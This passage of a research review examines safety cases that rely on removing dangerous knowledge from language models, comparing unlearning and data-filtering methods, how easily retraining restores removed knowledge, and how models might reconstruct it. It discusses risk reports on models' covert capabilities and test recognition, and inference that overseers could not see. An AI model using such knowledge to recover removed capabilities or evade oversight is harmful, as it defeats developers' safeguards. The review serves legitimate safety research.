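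A model can fail a proxy task because it never became strong enough, or because it is strong in general but lacks particular knowledge that the developer removed. The six premises don't distinguish between these cases, but a developer who relies on removal needs a seventh premise, that what the model retains, together with anything a user might supply, is not enough to rebuild what was removed or to do the task without it.

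A safety case for a weak model hardly needs the extra premise, because the model's weakness also stops it from rebuilding the missing capability. If it can't follow a long laboratory protocol, it won't be able to work one out either. By contrast, a strong model trained on filtered data still has skills in chemistry, programming and reasoning that it could use to fill the gap. The seventh premise is worth stating separately from the fifth because the fifth mostly concerns changes after release, whereas a model might fill the gap during a single conversation without changing at all.

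| | Never strong enough | Taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model fails | It lacks general skill | It lacks specific knowledge |
| Easier versions of the task | It fails many of these too | It may pass most of them |
| What would make it succeed | A stronger model, or much more training | The missing facts, from a user, further training or its own reasoning |
| As models improve | The argument stops working | The knowledge may still be missing, but rebuilding it gets easier |

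The second row weakens the margin of safety. A developer can show that a weak model is far from dangerous by pointing to the easier tasks it fails. A model with a piece of the capability removed may do very well until it needs that piece, and its score doesn't show how small the piece is.

Clymer and colleagues treat removal as a form of control rather than inability, discussing data filtering and unlearning in an appendix on control alongside monitoring and isolation. They suggest that developers keep checking whether a model has relearned the dangerous facts and erase them again if it has. They rate the possible strength of this argument as weak to moderate, compared with strong for tests of dangerous capabilities. Many harmful strategies, such as persuading people to help, don't depend on particular facts, and removing the skills behind them might damage the model's general reasoning.

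Calling removal a control makes sense for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It fits an open-weight model badly, because Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for any control argument, and the developer can't erase a relearned fact from a copy someone else has downloaded. However, filtering is one of the few safeguards that stays with a model when someone downloads it.

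They do give removal their highest rating for scalability and capability tests their lowest. They reason that a system, however capable, is unlikely to carry out certain plans without certain facts. Their example is a cyberattack that requires knowing something about the server's operating system. This argument is persuasive for arbitrary facts, such as which software a particular company installed, because a model can't work them out from general knowledge. It is less persuasive for facts that follow from textbook chemistry, which a more capable model should be better at deriving.

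### What failing a proxy task shows

The inference from a failed test to a real inability works in only one direction. It requires that any model able to do the real task would pass the test:

Pr(pass the test | able to do the real task) ≈ 1

Passing a test can be strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability even if failing it is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Veteran status and sex are related in the same way: most veterans are men, but so are many non-veterans. A safety case that infers absence from a failed test therefore needs more than evidence that models that pass are usually dangerous.

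Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do the dangerous task. Able models pass the test 90% of the time and others pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is able drops to 2.7%:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

Now suppose the developer has filtered out the facts that the test asks about. Some models that fail the test could still do the real task, because a user could paste the facts into the prompt or the model could work them out. If models that can do the task now pass the test only 40% of the time, a model that fails still has a 14% chance of being able to do the task, about five times as high as before. The chance is higher because removing the facts has weakened the link between the test and the task, even though the test is unchanged.

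This is a particular problem for tests of recall. One of the example proxy tasks from Clymer and colleagues is to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly. A low score is a reasonable sign that an ordinary model lacks the dangerous capability, since a model that knows little about the subject will probably be little help with it, but for a filtered model it may only confirm that the filter worked.

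A developer who relies on removal would do better to choose tests that the removal didn't target. For example, evaluators could give the model the missing facts and test what it can do with them, or ask it to solve harmless problems that require the same kind of reasoning. Goemans and colleagues already require separate evidence, from experiments or expert opinion, that proxy tasks are adequate. For a filtered model, that evidence should come from tests on filtered models, because results from unfiltered models may not carry over.

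### What developers have said about removal

The clearest statement from a large developer is in OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. OpenAI claims input removal, stating that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data with filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o.

OpenAI bases its conclusion about risk on other evidence. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model didn't reach the "High" level in its safety policy. This is close to the third premise of the inability argument. OpenAI also reports that existing open models nearly matched the fine-tuned version on most of the tests, which is an argument about how much danger the release adds. OpenAI does not claim that the filter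 caused the low results, or that nobody could rebuild the filtered knowledge from what remained. Since the model stayed below the threshold even after this fine-tuning, the safety case may not need either claim, provided that the tests would have detected a dangerous model.

Anthropic's blog post on filtering reports an experiment and is not a safety case for a product. The company has publicly defended its biological safeguards on other grounds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justifies strong safeguards by citing worrying results in trials of how much the models help with biology, and possible misuse that the company had blocked. Mowshowitz summarises this as "bio filtering", which a reader could mistake for filtering of training data. But an appeal to blocked misuse is a control argument, and the blocking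 would hardly be necessary if the capability were absent.

Control arguments also have a weakness, because they hold only while the controls keep working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap would have mattered less if the models had lacked the dangerous knowledge.

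### How evaluators use limited capability in 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. Others concern the models' training, Anthropic's safeguards and whether it has considered enough threats. Anthropic notes, among other limitations, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either, if true, would be a defeater in Goemans and colleagues' sense.

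*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, rated the overall risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate to "low".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In one review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. But they attribute this mostly to what the models couldn't yet do, and less to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They also doubt that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

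In October 2026, the safety case for some of the world's most capable models therefore still relied heavily on an inability argument. It was the first kind of inability argument, that the models aren't strong enough, so it will stop holding as they improve. This may already be happening in another area, the automation of research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability had saturated. The models scored too close to the top for the tests to show a limit, so Anthropic could no longer use failure on them as evidence of inability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July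 but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

As this first kind of inability disappears, developers have more reason to rely on removal, but outsiders may not be able to check their claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and would rather have outside investigators produce and publish new evidence than grade companies' safety cases. A claim of removal could be more precise than most, because a developer could publish what its filter looked for, how much text it discarded and how the model performed when testers supplied the missing facts. However, a detailed account of what is missing would also help anyone who wanted to put it back, so developers would probably have to share some of that evidence only with trusted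 evaluators.

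## How are capabilities removed from AI models, and does the removal last?

Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model or keep the model from learning it in the first place. Removing it after training is much cheaper, but in most tests the knowledge has come back after a little further training. Keeping it out from the start has lasted better. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further.

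### Unlearning in a finished model

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced an unlearning method along with its questions, and later research often uses both as a starting point. The method is called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU makes a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) useless when the text is about a hazardous subject:

1. The developer collects some text on the hazardous subject and some harmless text.
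2. The developer picks a random direction, u, and keeps it fixed.
3. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes its activations h at one layer towards a large multiple of u, whatever the text says.
4. When the model reads harmless text, training keeps h close to h₀, the original model's activations.

Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on harmless text

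Here c sets the size of the push, and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every hazardous sentence.

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model also did about as badly on 122 biology questions that the benchmark's creators had withheld as too sensitive to publish, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for them. But RMU also greatly reduced the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

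They also looked for hidden knowledge. A linear classifier trained to read the answers from the activations did only slightly better than chance, and an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer produced gibberish. As with concept erasure, though, the information may remain even if a linear classifier can't find it. The paper acknowledges that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

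This is probably because RMU trains a model to scramble its activations, which the model can do without changing most of the parameters that store the facts. The facts can therefore remain in the model even when they are hard to retrieve.

### Testing whether the facts are hidden or gone

Suppose a tester retrains an unlearned model on the missing facts and its score improves. The model might have recovered old knowledge or simply learned the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this ambiguity by using facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events:

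1. Choose a set of independent facts that the model knows, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Retrain the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

If the model no longer holds the facts in V, retraining on T can't supply them, and the score on V should stay close to what guessing would produce. If the score rises, the facts must still have been in the model's parameters, and retraining on T removed whatever was keeping the model from answering on both T and V.

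Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model that learned that date instead. If unlearning truly removes the date, nobody could tell from the final parameters which of the two worlds a model came from. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's parameters before unlearning, U(θ) is its parameters afterwards, and I is the information they share. This is the same condition as Pr(S | P) = Pr(S) for the lender, with the model's parameters in place of the loan file.

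They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They summarise the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning hadn't done much damage to general ability. This rate somewhat overstates the recovery, because even a model with no memory of the facts gets some answers right. If each question has four options and the original model scores 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is still much closer to the original 80% than to the 25% expected from guessing.

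If the test brings V back, the knowledge was still in the model, but failing to bring it back doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because some other kind of training might still recover it. For example, an unlearning method might make a model answer only when the prompt contains a secret password, and ordinary retraining might never reveal this. The test also works only for facts that nobody could guess from other facts. Deeb and Roger had to drop WMDP questions that tested skills or relied on the same piece of information, so their results provide little direct evidence about whether a model has lost a skill.

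Unlearning worked much better on invented birthdays, which the researchers had just taught the model in a separate round of training. Experiments that insert artificial facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

### When harmless training brings knowledge back

Knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned the facts about ten of them. They retrained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked about other details of the forgotten authors' lives. The other asked for the names of different authors, in wording similar to the forgotten questions.

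The similarly worded questions restored far more of the forgotten names, even though they contained none of those names. Earlier researchers had concluded that the topic of the new text mattered most, but Yoon and colleagues point out that those researchers had trained models more on some sets of text than on others. When Yoon and colleagues corrected for this in a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

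As a remedy, they also suggest paraphrasing the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it. This reduced the later recovery and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The invented biographies are very formulaic, so wording may matter less for real scientific writing. Still, a business that trains an unlearned model to answer customers' emails could weaken the safeguard without mentioning the dangerous subject.

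*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. When a model processes text about hazardous biology, most of the variation in its activations lies along directions that it also uses for ordinary text. Some of these directions correspond to common words such as "the", and others to broad terms such as "virus". Standard unlearning methods mostly change these shared directions, which damages general ability. Further training tends to change the same directions, so it easily reverses the edit.

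The RepSelect method weakens the shared directions in each update, so that most of the change falls on directions more specific to the hazardous text. After retraining, it had reduced the probability of the forgotten answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods. In this comparison, each method was stopped once it had disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text by a small fixed amount. On biology, the older methods had removed very little knowledge by then, so part of RepSelect's advantage comes from the strict limit. But developers who want to keep a model useful face a similar limit.

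### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* instead tried to prevent the model from learning the hazardous subject, by filtering its training data. The filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents pass. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which discards those that seem too close to the hazardous subject. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that fails the first check, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

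The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Filtering caused no visible loss on general tests. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions in which the model completes a statement instead of choosing a lettered option. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model.

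The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Retraining on harmless data quickly undid those later safeguards but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not very much. It is about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and a determined attacker could pay for more. The paper argues that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. It notes that the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. The argument is plausible for rare expertise, but the paper doesn't test how much effort a real attacker would need.

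Anthropic's filtering study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect, with accuracy on WMDP falling from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on science, code or other general tests. A model that starts so close to guessing can't show a large drop, so the study is stronger evidence that filtering can preserve useful knowledge than that it removes most dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues left retraining to future work.

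A large model with written instructions was the best of their classifiers at recognising harmful documents that another AI had written for the test. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data unexpectedly did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A filter's accuracy on artificial examples therefore does not show how well it works on real text.

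### Filtering single words

Filtering whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two is a problem, and a model can still learn from small fragments that remain. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore classify individual tokens. They don't train the model to predict the flagged tokens, which they either leave in the text for it to read or replace with a blank marker.

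In one study, researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical ability while preserving biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, blanking out tokens made the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For filtering documents, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios overstate the difference in ability, because prediction improves slowly as computing power increases. But the model trained with blanked-out tokens also scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

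Filtering became more effective as the models got larger, and it was about ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a subject to know when to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

### Removable compartments

Filtering training data produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer virology capabilities to vetted laboratories but not to the public would have to train two models. It would also need accurate labels, because a filter can't remove text that nobody has recognised as hazardous.

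*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid both problems. For each passage, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually 1 or 0. Where the mask is 0, the passage can't change that part of the network. A developer can use the mask to direct what the model learns from hazardous text into a chosen region, then later delete that region.

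In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a small model's knowledge of forests and trees, which it learned from children's stories. They added neurons to the model, routed learning from words in the stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the stories had labels, this removed the subject better than filtering the training data did.

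The reason seems to be an effect that researchers call absorption. They routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations, and that number also became linked to Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, it also learns from related text that isn't labelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found the same tendency with Wikipedia's biology articles. Its version of gradient routing removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than two document filters did.

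GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, builds the compartments into the network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules beside the main part of each layer, one for each sensitive subject. Training follows different rules for different text:

- **General text** always updates the main network. Some of the time a random module is also active, so that the main network learns to work with or without it.
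- **Sensitive text** passes through the main network and the matching module. It always updates the module, but updates the main network only some of the time.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes the general parameters as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the experiment with realistic data, they were frozen for only about half the batches of such text. Updating them on the other batches makes the capability stronger when the module is on, but leaves more of the capability behind after someone deletes the module.

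That experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and training the modular model took a fifth of the computing used to train the five filtered models in the comparison. When only half of the data was labeled, GRAM did much better than filtering.

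Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability on a subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it first predicted text on that subject equally well. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on one it dropped, which means that on the dropped topic it matched an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A filtered model scored 0.65. The two lower scores are well above zero because a model that has never read a story about deadlines can still predict most of the words in one. Encouragingly, the gap between kept and dropped subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

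The retraining test was much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance* because it used hundreds of times less text. Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says none of its production models uses GRAM, and it isn't sure any ever will.

### Moving knowledge into a compartment afterwards

GRAM requires training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to get a similar result from a finished model. Their method, REX, uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX has five steps:

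1. Find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add copies of them to the model and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Both can update the router, while the parameters shared by all text stay frozen.
3. Train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
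4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply a light version of RMU to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remains.

Much of the removal happens in the last step, RMU. On the Qwen3.5 model, the deletion lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, and RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. Some of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the old experts or the shared parameters after the deletion.

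Jin and colleagues then gave the model ordinary instruction training without life-science material. Its biology score rose to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the strongest competing method on this model, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost back to the original level. This is another case of harmless training restoring knowledge that a model seemed to have lost.

The 42.8% figure applies only if the developer puts the new experts back, trains the complete model and then deletes them again, which removes much of what the model relearns. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, and when Jin and colleagues trained that version directly, the score rose to 63.0%. This figure is more relevant for an open-weight model, and it is still much better than RMU alone. Both figures come from harmless training, so neither measures how well REX would resist deliberate retraining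 on hazardous text.

REX also reduced general ability more. The paper's headline figure, an MMLU change of less than 3 points, is the difference between the model with and without its new experts. The score fell from the original model's 82.4% to 77.2%, then recovered to 78.7% after the instruction training. Much of the loss was in biology and health.

### How the results compare

| Method and model | Hazardous test, before and after removal | General ability | After further training |
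|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology: 63.7% → 31.2% | MMLU: 58.1% → 57.1% | At least 88% recovery when Deeb and Roger tested RMU on another model |
| RMU, Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology: 83.2% → 44.1% | MMLU: 82.4% → 82.4% | 78.3% |
| Document filtering, Chen and colleagues | WMDP: 33.7% → 30.8% | No significant drop | Not tested |
| Document filtering, *Deep Ignorance* | WMDP biology: about chance when completing statements | No visible drop | Resistant up to 300 million tokens |
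| Token filtering, 1.8 billion parameters | Medical exams (a stand-in): about chance | No noticeable drop | About ten times as robust as unlearning |
| GRAM, 800 million parameters | Close to filtering | Close to an ordinary model | Close to filtering, in a small test |
| REX, Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology: 83.2% → 32.4% | MMLU: 82.4% → 77.2% | 42.8%, or 63.0% when training starts from the public version |

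Only the two Qwen3.5 rows use the same model and the same further training. The other rows differ in model size, subject and the effort put into recovery, so the table can't be used to rank all the methods. It shows, however, that the score immediately after removal is a poor guide to how long the removal will last. Later training recovered much more after RMU than after REX, although RMU's score immediately after removal was slightly lower (31.2% on Zephyr-7B, against 32.4% for REX on Qwen3.5).

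Filtering has the best evidence for open-weight models. GRAM may be as good and more flexible, but nobody has shown that it works in a very large model or withstands a serious attempt at retraining. REX is attractive to a developer who has a finished model and can't afford to train another, provided that the developer's safety case uses the score for the version it releases.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

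*Deep Ignorance* tested how well filtered models can use facts they never learned. An AI model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who could read the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

This is mainly a test of reading comprehension, and finding an answer in a short passage is much easier than carrying out a long project.

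The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it detects the unwanted subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the passage. The two safeguards complement each other because filtering resists retraining better, while circuit breaking limits the use of supplied text. No combination withstood retraining and supplied text at once.

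A company that keeps control of its model can prevent unauthorised retraining, so adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may be worthwhile. But if the model has a search tool, it can find the missing facts without the user supplying them, so the company may need to filter the search results as well as the training data.

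## Can a model rebuild a removed capability from benign knowledge?

Filtering and unlearning both leave a model with a great deal of harmless knowledge, which may imply some of what they remove. Barez and colleagues warned in January 2025 that even after a model has successfully unlearned a particular chemical synthesis or hacking technique, it may reconstruct it by recombining the benign knowledge it kept. Experiments with family trees, hidden cities and biological sequences show that some of what is missing can be inferred from the knowledge that remains. None of them shows a model rebuilding a whole dangerous capability, so the claim still rests largely on argument for the cases that worry developers most.

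### What the original claim rested on

Barez and colleagues wrote a survey and position paper without experiments, and they cite no study where they state the claim. They argue that a fact tends to be a localised piece of information, whereas a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A developer who deletes one piece may leave enough of the others for the model to rebuild the capability. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of software attacks still has the basic programming concepts that people use to build them.

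The paper's claim gets stronger between the introduction, where models "may" reconstruct a capability, and the conclusion, where the emergence of dangerous capabilities from benign knowledge is "an inherent limitation that unlearning cannot fully address". The paper cites experiments in which unlearned knowledge came back, including Deeb and Roger's, but in their test the knowledge had never left the parameters, so the model didn't have to rebuild it.

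It helps to keep three routes apart, because they call for different safeguards.

| Route | Where the missing knowledge comes from | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Further training, which either teaches the subject again or uncovers what unlearning had hidden | Keeping the parameters private, or making retraining expensive |
| Looking it up | The user's prompt or a search tool | Screening prompts and search results |
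| Reconstruction | Benign knowledge that the developer chose to keep | Removing some of that knowledge too, or weakening the model's reasoning |

Blocking reconstruction would make a model less useful to everyone, so it is important to know how often reconstruction happens. A fair test has to rule out relearning and lookup, so the model gets no further training on the subject, no search tool and no hints in the prompt. Models that never saw the material provide the cleanest evidence, because an unlearned model's right answer may come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

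### Deduction in a family tree

Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about privacy, where a developer has to remove identifiable facts about a person rather than a broad capability. But even a single fact can be hard to remove if other facts imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain in the model.

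Here is a slightly extended version of their example. A model knows five things:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Camila's husband is Xavier.
5. Wyatt was born in 1950.

Suppose a developer wants the model to forget fact 1. Deleting only fact 1 achieves little, because fact 2 gives the same information in reverse. If the developer deletes fact 2 as well, facts 3 and 4 still imply that Wyatt is Camila's child, at least under a rule that ignores stepchildren. So the developer has to delete facts 1 and 2, plus either 3 or 4.

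In symbols, let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R the rules of inference. Write Ω(K ∖ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts, including those facts themselves. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. They first list the minimal sets of deletions that would stop the target from being deduced, which here are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, and use the set that the method came closest to completing. Recall is the share of that set that the method deleted, and accuracy is the share of all the other facts that it kept. A method that deleted facts 1, 2 and 5 would have a recall of 2/3, because it needed one more deletion, and an accuracy of 1/2, because it needlessly deleted one of the two other facts, Wyatt's birth year. If recall is below 1, there is still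 at least one way to deduce the target.

The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They taught the facts to four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time.

The best method could remove only the target fact without much damage, but deep unlearning was much harder. At a recall of at least 0.8, the highest average accuracy for any combination of method and model was 77%, so removing one fact also removed nearly a quarter of the facts that the model should have kept. That threshold is lenient, because a recall of 0.8 still leaves the target deducible. Most of the lost facts were other family relationships, while the models retained jobs, birthplaces and birth years better. Deep unlearning was difficult partly because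 a single fact could require more than ten deletions.

The better methods did less damage in the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better represent how facts are related, which may help unlearning remove the related facts too.

Their test checks whether the supporting facts are still in the model, not whether the model draws the conclusion. That is a sensible standard for privacy, because a person could extract facts 3 and 4 and deduce the conclusion themselves. For a dangerous capability, the test shows that the supporting facts remain, but not that the model, or a user with little training, could put them together.

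### Cutting the supporting facts

A method from September 2026 tries to find the ingredients and remove as few of them as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, work in three stages:

1. **Search.** They ask the model about the subject of the target fact and follow the people and things it mentions, looking for chains of facts that lead to the answer. They also read candidate names from the model's internal layers, in case it holds links that its answers leave out.
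2. **Select.** A language model judges whether each chain really implies the target. Chains also drop out if the original model doesn't confidently know every fact in them.
3. **Sever.** They choose the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain and unlearn those facts along with the target. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

Their example comes from the Harry Potter novels, in which Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that forgets this can still infer it from the fact that they have the same parents. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Deleting all four facts removes a total confidence of 3.0. The smallest deletion that blocks the inference removes only the two facts about Ginny's parents, for a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and keeps the two about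 Ron's.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 facts from the novels, with two models and five unlearning methods. The results below are for negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The forgetting score measures how much each chain has weakened, and a score of 1 means every chain is broken. "Nearby answers" are answers about other facts within three steps of the target.

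| What they unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Target and every supporting fact found | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Target and the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% |

Deleting every supporting fact severely damaged Gemma, whose score on a separate reasoning test also fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided this but broke far fewer of the chains. On Qwen, the minimum cut worked well and general knowledge barely declined, but 22% of nearby answers changed, twice as many as when only the target was unlearned. This local damage is harmless in a test about a novel, but a vaccine researcher may need the knowledge closest to a dangerous piece of virology.

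The method also got weaker as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues think the search may have missed more of the supporting chains for the additional targets. On Gemma, the search found only about half as many valid chains as they found by searching a separately built map of the novels' facts.

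How well this would work for a dangerous capability probably depends on how the model could derive that capability from its other knowledge. If every route passes through a few obscure facts, a developer could block the capability by removing only those facts, and the rule for choosing cuts favours facts the model holds with little confidence. If the capability follows from textbook chemistry by many routes, no small cut would block it. Chemistry also has no list of 48 rules from which a developer could work out all the routes.

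### Induction from thousands of hints

Filtering may also leave behind many faint hints, none of which implies the missing fact on its own. This is closer to redundant encoding, where a lender's data reveal race through many weak clues. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model can combine such hints during training. The concern behind the paper is that a developer might remove every statement of a hazardous fact but leave evidence of it in, say, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures.

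In the main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one, and several circles together determine its location. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. None of these training examples named the hidden city or its country.

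The trained model could identify City 50337 as Paris. Across five hidden cities, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food people commonly eat in the hidden city, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. They did this without writing out any reasoning, so an overseer reading their output would not have seen the inference. An untrained model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, which suggests that the trained models had worked out the answer during training.

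In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips and tested whether the models learned the difference between a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Each flip is weak evidence. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 8/7, and a tail multiplies them by 2/3. Telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't very accurate in absolute terms, but the researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities they gave for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

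These results show that a model can learn a fact even when every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training data. They are weaker evidence about real filtered data. Each hidden city had over 5,000 training examples, all using the same label, whereas real hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. The models also struggled with more complicated mathematical functions and did poorly when the data mixed two functions without naming either. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake.

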